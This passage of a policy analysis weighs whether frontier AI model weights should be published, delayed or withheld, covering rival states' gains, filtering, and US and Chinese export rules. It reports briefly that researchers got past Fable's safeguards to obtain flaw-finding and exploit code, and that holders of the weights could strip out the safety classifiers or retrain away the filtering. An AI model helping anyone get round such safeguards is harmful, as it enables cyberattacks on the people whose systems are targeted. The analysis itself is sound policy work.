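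There is some reason to expect a figure well below 80%. METR quotes Anthropic as saying its redactions removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", so some of Anthropic's speed-up may come from methods that a rival would not get with the weights. Chinese labs also have fewer chips for experiments.

On the other hand, the weights would give a lab help that covert users of Claude may not get. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 describes a safeguard that passes requests about developing frontier models to a weaker Opus model. If Fable 5.2 has the same safeguard, a lab with the weights could run the model without it.

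Even the high estimate may be too low if research gains compound. Cotra argues that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration implies superintelligence within a year. If so, a seven-month advantage would be more than half the time left before superintelligence, and counting the research days gained would miss most of its value. A lab with too few chips might still be unable to use much of that time.

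### A state without a frontier lab

A state that can't train a leading model has to rely on the best published one. In early December 2026 that was Kimi K3.1 Pro, so Ergo added nothing to such a state's general capability. Fable 5.2 would add 31 points on the Progress Index until another lab published an equal model, again in 37 to 215 days. Unlike China, the state would have no domestic lab that could give it that model before its release.

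This estimate assumes that the state can run the best open-weight model. A server with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes of memory. That is plenty for the 4-bit version of Ergo but too little for Kimi K3, which would take about 1,400 at 4 bits. If K3.1 Pro is the same size as K3, a unit with one such server could run Ergo but neither Kimi model. Its alternative to Ergo might then be GLM-5.3, if that fits. Ergo beats GLM-5.3 on 11 of the 12 tests in Amazon's comparison. So a release can help such a state if it is better than everything else the state can run, even if it is not the best in the world. Amazon left out DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models, so one of those may be a better choice for a small server.

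Assuming Fable 5.2 takes ten times as much memory as Ergo, the 4-bit version would need about 45 H200s, or six servers. A government could probably find that many for an important project even under export controls, but it could not offer the model to many users.

The state has no frontier lab to speed up, so the research gain is zero. Its engineers could fine-tune Fable 5.2 on the national language or military documents, as they could with Kimi. For routine translation and paperwork, the difference between the two models would probably be small. Hacking is the main exception, because Russia and North Korea have skilled hackers who could use Fable 5.2 immediately. Their cyber advantage would again last 93 to 185 days, or longer if China stopped publishing its best models.

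Beijing's policy could change this estimate more than any other input. If China restricted its next frontier models to domestic use, Iran or North Korea could keep Kimi K3.1 Pro but would have to wait for an American or European lab to publish a model as good as Fable 5.2. Ergo was 175 days behind the closed frontier when it came out. With the same lag, a published model matching Fable 5.2 would arrive on 3 May 2027, 148 days after the release of Fable 5.2's weights. If Chinese labs had matched Fable 5.2 with a 64-day lag but kept their models unpublished, China's advantage from the release would have lasted 37 days, a quarter as long as Iran's or North Korea's.

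## Deciding whether to release, delay or withhold

A developer or government deciding whether to release a model has to weigh the rival's gain against what its own side gets from publishing. It also has to consider that it can reverse a decision to withhold the model but not a decision to publish it.

### Publish now or wait

Waiting until the rival has an equal model removes the rival's advantage but postpones the benefits of the release. If the rival would catch up in D months, then

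net gain from publishing now = D × (monthly benefit − monthly harm) + benefits lost for good by waiting − harms that outlast D

The harm of releasing a model is the damage that the rival's gain does to the releasing side. If no benefit or harm from release lasts beyond D, the time until the rival could train such a model itself, then D changes how much is at stake but not which choice is better. A short lead is therefore not in itself a reason to publish, because it also reduces what the releasing side loses by waiting.

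Suppose D is three months, and the release brings the releasing side 2 units of benefit and 1 unit of harm a month (all figures here are invented). With no lasting effects, publishing now is better than waiting by 3 units. Now suppose that the rival's hackers would use the three months to enter networks and stay there, causing a lasting harm of 10 units, and that waiting would permanently lose foreign customers worth 4 units. The net value of publishing now rather than waiting is then 3 + 4 − 10 = −3 units, so waiting is better.

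Doubt about what the model can do is another reason to wait. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it has a dangerous ability that testers have missed, and that publishing such a model would cause 100 units of harm. Two more months of testing would find the ability, if it exists, 80% of the time, reducing the expected harm by 8 units. Postponing the model's benefits would lose 4 units, so the testing is worthwhile. It would not be worthwhile for a closed service that the developer could shut down after only 10 units of harm, because the testing would then reduce the expected harm by just 0.8 units.

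### What the releasing side gains

The most visible benefit of releasing a model is gaining users abroad. Cheung and Wang report that developers have published more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face, and that Singapore's national AI programme built a recent model on it. Sharma (2026) explains in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* how Chinese companies earn money from models they give away. Alibaba uses Qwen to attract customers to its cloud business. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosting companies to negotiate a separate agreement, and the company's revenue from paid access has reportedly tripled since the release.

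Widespread use can also bring influence over standards. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor quoted by Cheung and Wang, argues that countries adopting Chinese models will naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with them. In August 2025 DeepSeek released a model in an unusual data format that it said was designed for the next generation of Chinese chips. Eight Chinese chipmakers had a later DeepSeek model running on its release day.

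Sharma compares this with Huawei's sales of telecoms equipment. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural American networks, and the approved costs later rose to $4.98 billion. But AI models are much easier to replace. Sharma accepts that a ministry can retrain on an American model within months, and that the main regional models in Southeast Asia deliberately mix American and Chinese base models. Sharma thinks users depend on a supplier because they need its next release. A single American release therefore gives the United States little influence unless users expect more to follow.

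Outside researchers can also improve and test open models. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Lambert traces part of K3's design to Gated Delta Networks, an idea from late 2024 that academics did much to develop. Qwen's latest models use a related design. As these models show, Chinese labs can use outside research as easily as American labs can, so the releasing side should not count all of it as its own gain.

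A release can also reduce reliance on the rival's models. According to an essay in Just Security, closing American open models would probably not slow China, but would push the rest of the world towards Chinese ones. To estimate this benefit, an assessor should count only the users who would otherwise have chosen a Chinese model or gone without. Amazon's Ergo may win few foreign users from the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it is more useful to organisations that can't use Chinese models, such as the Pentagon, which Congress ordered to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days.

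### Whether open models weaken the firms that fund frontier work

After Kimi K3 came out, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier AI. Francis (2026), in Palladium magazine, explains how they do this. Research and training can account for more than half of a major lab's computing costs. A company that downloads a finished model pays only to run it, so it can charge less than a lab that also has to recover the cost of training.

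Lambert agrees that open models reduce the leading labs' profits and valuations. He still thinks the effect is good for society, because AI spreads more widely, fewer companies control it, and people have more time to deal with new capabilities.

In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026) is unconvinced by Ball's argument. Stout argues that free models are little threat if customers keep paying for the best ones, and that if customers switch, the best models were not worth the extra price. Stout points to Linux, a free operating system that copied many functions of commercial ones and became the foundation of Android and much of cloud computing. Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* adds that open-weight models are not free to use, because every answer requires computing power.

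Stout's argument leaves out timing. Even if customers value a new model highly, an open model may match it before the lab recovers its training costs. So far, this risk has not put investors off. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that a funding round shortly before June 2026 valued Anthropic at $965 billion. That was almost a year and a half after DeepSeek released R1. Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro came out after the funding round, however, so the valuation doesn't settle whether open models will deter investors.

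Only the additional pressure on the labs matters when deciding whether to release a model. Chinese open models already hold down prices, so Ergo adds little pressure. If Anthropic published Fable 5.2, any company with enough chips could sell Anthropic's best model without paying to train it. Francis proposes that the government subsidise frontier training and keep the most capable models for itself and its partners. His case depends on the disputed idea that AI research will compound into a permanent advantage.

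### Waiting for the rival

Lambert considers it very safe for the best models to stay closed for several months before similar open-weight models appear. But it is hard to know when the rival has caught up. On the central estimate, China matches Fable 5.2's general capability on 9 March 2027, but it could match the model's hacking ability at any time from then until 9 June. If Anthropic published the weights in March, it might still give China three months of better hacking. A developer that waits should therefore do so until the rival matches the model's most dangerous skill, and should judge this by testing actual models instead of relying on a forecast.

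The decision also depends on whether the rival has published its own model of equal capability. If a Chinese lab matches Fable 5.2 but keeps its model closed, an American release no longer helps China much, though it gives Russia, Iran and North Korea something new. If the Chinese lab publishes its model, foreign developers may already be building on it by the time the American one appears.

Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by only two weeks, which it used to strengthen the safeguards. Such a delay may make misuse harder for amateurs, and it gives software users a little time to install fixes. It barely reduces what a state gains from the model, because a state can remove the safeguards.

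### Filtered and weaker versions

A developer can try to remove a dangerous skill from a model before releasing it. Constantin reported that Moonshot took cyberattack material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. But the previous model had scored only 33%, so the filtering removed about a sixth of the improvement. In later tests by the UK AI Security Institute, the filtered model still performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5.

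Filtering hacking material out of a model's training data probably has a limited effect on its ability to hack, because attacking software takes much of the same skill as writing and understanding it. A state with experienced hackers can also retrain the model on the missing material. A useful test therefore measures how well the filtered model can hack after someone has tried to restore the skill.

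Publishing Fable's weights would remove Anthropic's distinction between Fable and Mythos. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share the same underlying model and that Fable's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of hacking. Someone running the weights could leave the classifiers out. To publish a safer Fable, Anthropic would have to train a different model.

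Another possibility is to publish a model no better than the rival's best. The rival gains very little, but users abroad have little reason to choose the model unless it is cheaper, easier to run or more trustworthy than the rival's.

### Access only through a service

Stout argues that a developer that sells access to a model but keeps the weights is best placed to stop large-scale distillation, because it sees new accounts, payments and patterns of questions before any regulator can. Detection is imperfect, as Anthropic's reports of millions of fraudulent exchanges show, but selling access still gives a rival less than releasing the weights would.

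A closed service is less attractive to foreign governments that want control. Sharma says American companies are selling the kind of dependence these governments are trying to escape. A developer can reduce this conflict by releasing a model in stages, first to defenders, then to paying customers, and later as published weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, proposes tying the degree of openness to a rigorous risk assessment. It finds no commonly adopted standards for deciding when or how to publish advanced models.

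### American rules

The first American rule on model weights, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion of January 2025, put a worldwide licence requirement on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted published weights and any closed model less powerful than the best published one. The threshold would therefore have risen as open models improved, in keeping with the logic of marginal risk.

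The rule's weakness was that it judged a model's power by the computation used to train it. DeepSeek-V3 matched Llama 3.1 405B with about an eleventh of the computation, so a valuable model could fall below the threshold. The rule also exempted published weights. A company would have needed a licence to send a powerful model's weights to one foreign customer, but not to publish them for everyone. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on LessWrong, criticises this exemption for leaving most open-source development uncontrolled.

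One reason for the exemption was that, six months earlier, NTIA had found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights. Another essay in Just Security points to the backlash against SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, and doubts that export controls could keep public information from particular countries. The Trump administration rescinded the framework two days before it was due to take effect, and Cheung and Wang report that nothing has replaced it. Stout notes that the export regulations generally still don't cover freely published software.

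The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported open models, which it described as geostrategically valuable because they could become global standards. It left developers to decide whether to release their models openly, and set no test for when a model would be too useful to a rival to publish.

### The June 2026 directive

In June 2026 the US administration restricted two Anthropic models even though the company had not published their weights. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for selected defenders on 9 June. On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, required a licence to give any foreign national, including Anthropic's employees, access to either model.

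Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials also told Anthropic about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

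When Anthropic tested the same tasks on other models, several weaker ones, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and all of them could write the same demonstration. If these results are right, blocking this bypass didn't deny China any capability. But Anthropic had an interest in that finding, and the finding doesn't address the broader worry in Lutnick's letter. A Chinese agency that got past all the safeguards would have had Mythos's hacking skill before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, though nobody has published evidence that any agency did so.

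The order's legal basis was doubtful too. Export control experts told Reuters that the regulations don't cover remote access, which is how nearly everyone uses these models. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, later told Congress that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He said other departments had not reviewed the decision and did not need to.

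Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, and the models were offline for 18 days, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). On 26 June Lutnick let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, 2026). It also trained a classifier that blocks the reported bypass more than 99% of the time but flags more harmless requests. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls, according to Cyber Security News (2026).

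The directive had drawbacks for the American side. Foreign customers learned that Washington could cut them off overnight, which strengthens the case for running a Chinese model on their own servers. Kahn reports that the AI critic Gary Marcus expected the directive to persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American labs to go home. But the government could reverse the order. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, the order would not have affected anyone who had downloaded them.

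Under the voluntary framework in an executive order of 2 June, developers can give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before release. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models* opposes banning open models but recommends that they face the same risk-reduction duties as closed ones. Such a review would be especially valuable before an open release, because officials could not correct a mistake afterwards.

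### How Beijing weighs its own releases

Beijing assesses the risk of releasing a model differently from Washington because China's main rival already has stronger models. A Chinese release gives the United States little general capability, so the greater danger is that criminals or other states will use the model, perhaps against China.

Tech Policy Press says open releases bring China users around the world, attention that helps start-ups find investors and staff, and pressure on American companies' prices. It considers a serious cyber threat more likely than domestic dissent to turn Beijing against them. Being a few months behind American labs may also reassure officials, because those labs will probably meet new dangers first, leaving China time to block a similar model.

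The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in the weeks before 8 July 2026 to discuss restricting foreign access to their best models, including unreleased ones. CNAS reports that the options included barring public release. In a speech on 17 July, Xi Jinping encouraged open source but also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Some Chinese scholars want firmer limits. Cheung and Wang describe a proposal by Huang Li to forbid publishing any model whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find system vulnerabilities.

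On 16 October the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, with comments due by 15 November. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not their use through websites, apps or APIs, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It provides for simpler licences for open-source exports and excludes technology that is already public. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for discovering vulnerabilities.

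China would therefore control the transfer of weights but not services, whereas the American directive restricted a service. China's approach makes more sense for limiting what rivals gain, because a company can cut off a service later.

The draft has not stopped open releases so far. By 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to publish models and license them for use overseas, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. The final rules could still be stricter, particularly if officials treat a general model that is good at finding software flaws as restricted technology.

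### Matching the option to the estimate

| Result of the estimate | Option that usually fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rival already has an equal or better model | publish now | Ergo |
| Short general lead, little hacking or military gain | publish now, unless waiting would cost few users | Llama 3.1 405B |
| Main danger is rare knowledge that is hard to restore | publish a filtered version after hostile retraining tests | a model with unusual knowledge of pathogens |
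| Model can enter networks that the rival's models can't | service only, starting with defenders, until an equal model is public and users have installed fixes | Fable 5.2 |
| Wide range that includes severe harm | more testing before any publication | a model far beyond earlier ones |

Assessors who accept the same estimate may still choose differently. One who expects early users to stay with a family of models will see waiting as a serious disadvantage. Another may think that foreign developers switch whenever something better appears, so a few months' delay makes almost no difference. They may also disagree about how quickly defenders would fix their software, or whether a lead in AI research compounds.

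The answer also depends on whose benefits count. Amazon can earn money from Ergo's popularity through its cloud business, but other people would bear most of the harm if a hostile state misused a more capable model. That may make a company too willing to release. Officials may be too cautious, because the public will blame them for an attack but is unlikely to credit them for research that an open model made possible.

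Assessors can also disagree about how heavily to weigh the risk that builds up over a series of small releases. A government worried about that risk could set a fixed limit on a dangerous skill, such as breaking into well-defended networks. It would then have to decide what to do when a foreign lab publishes a model that exceeds the limit.
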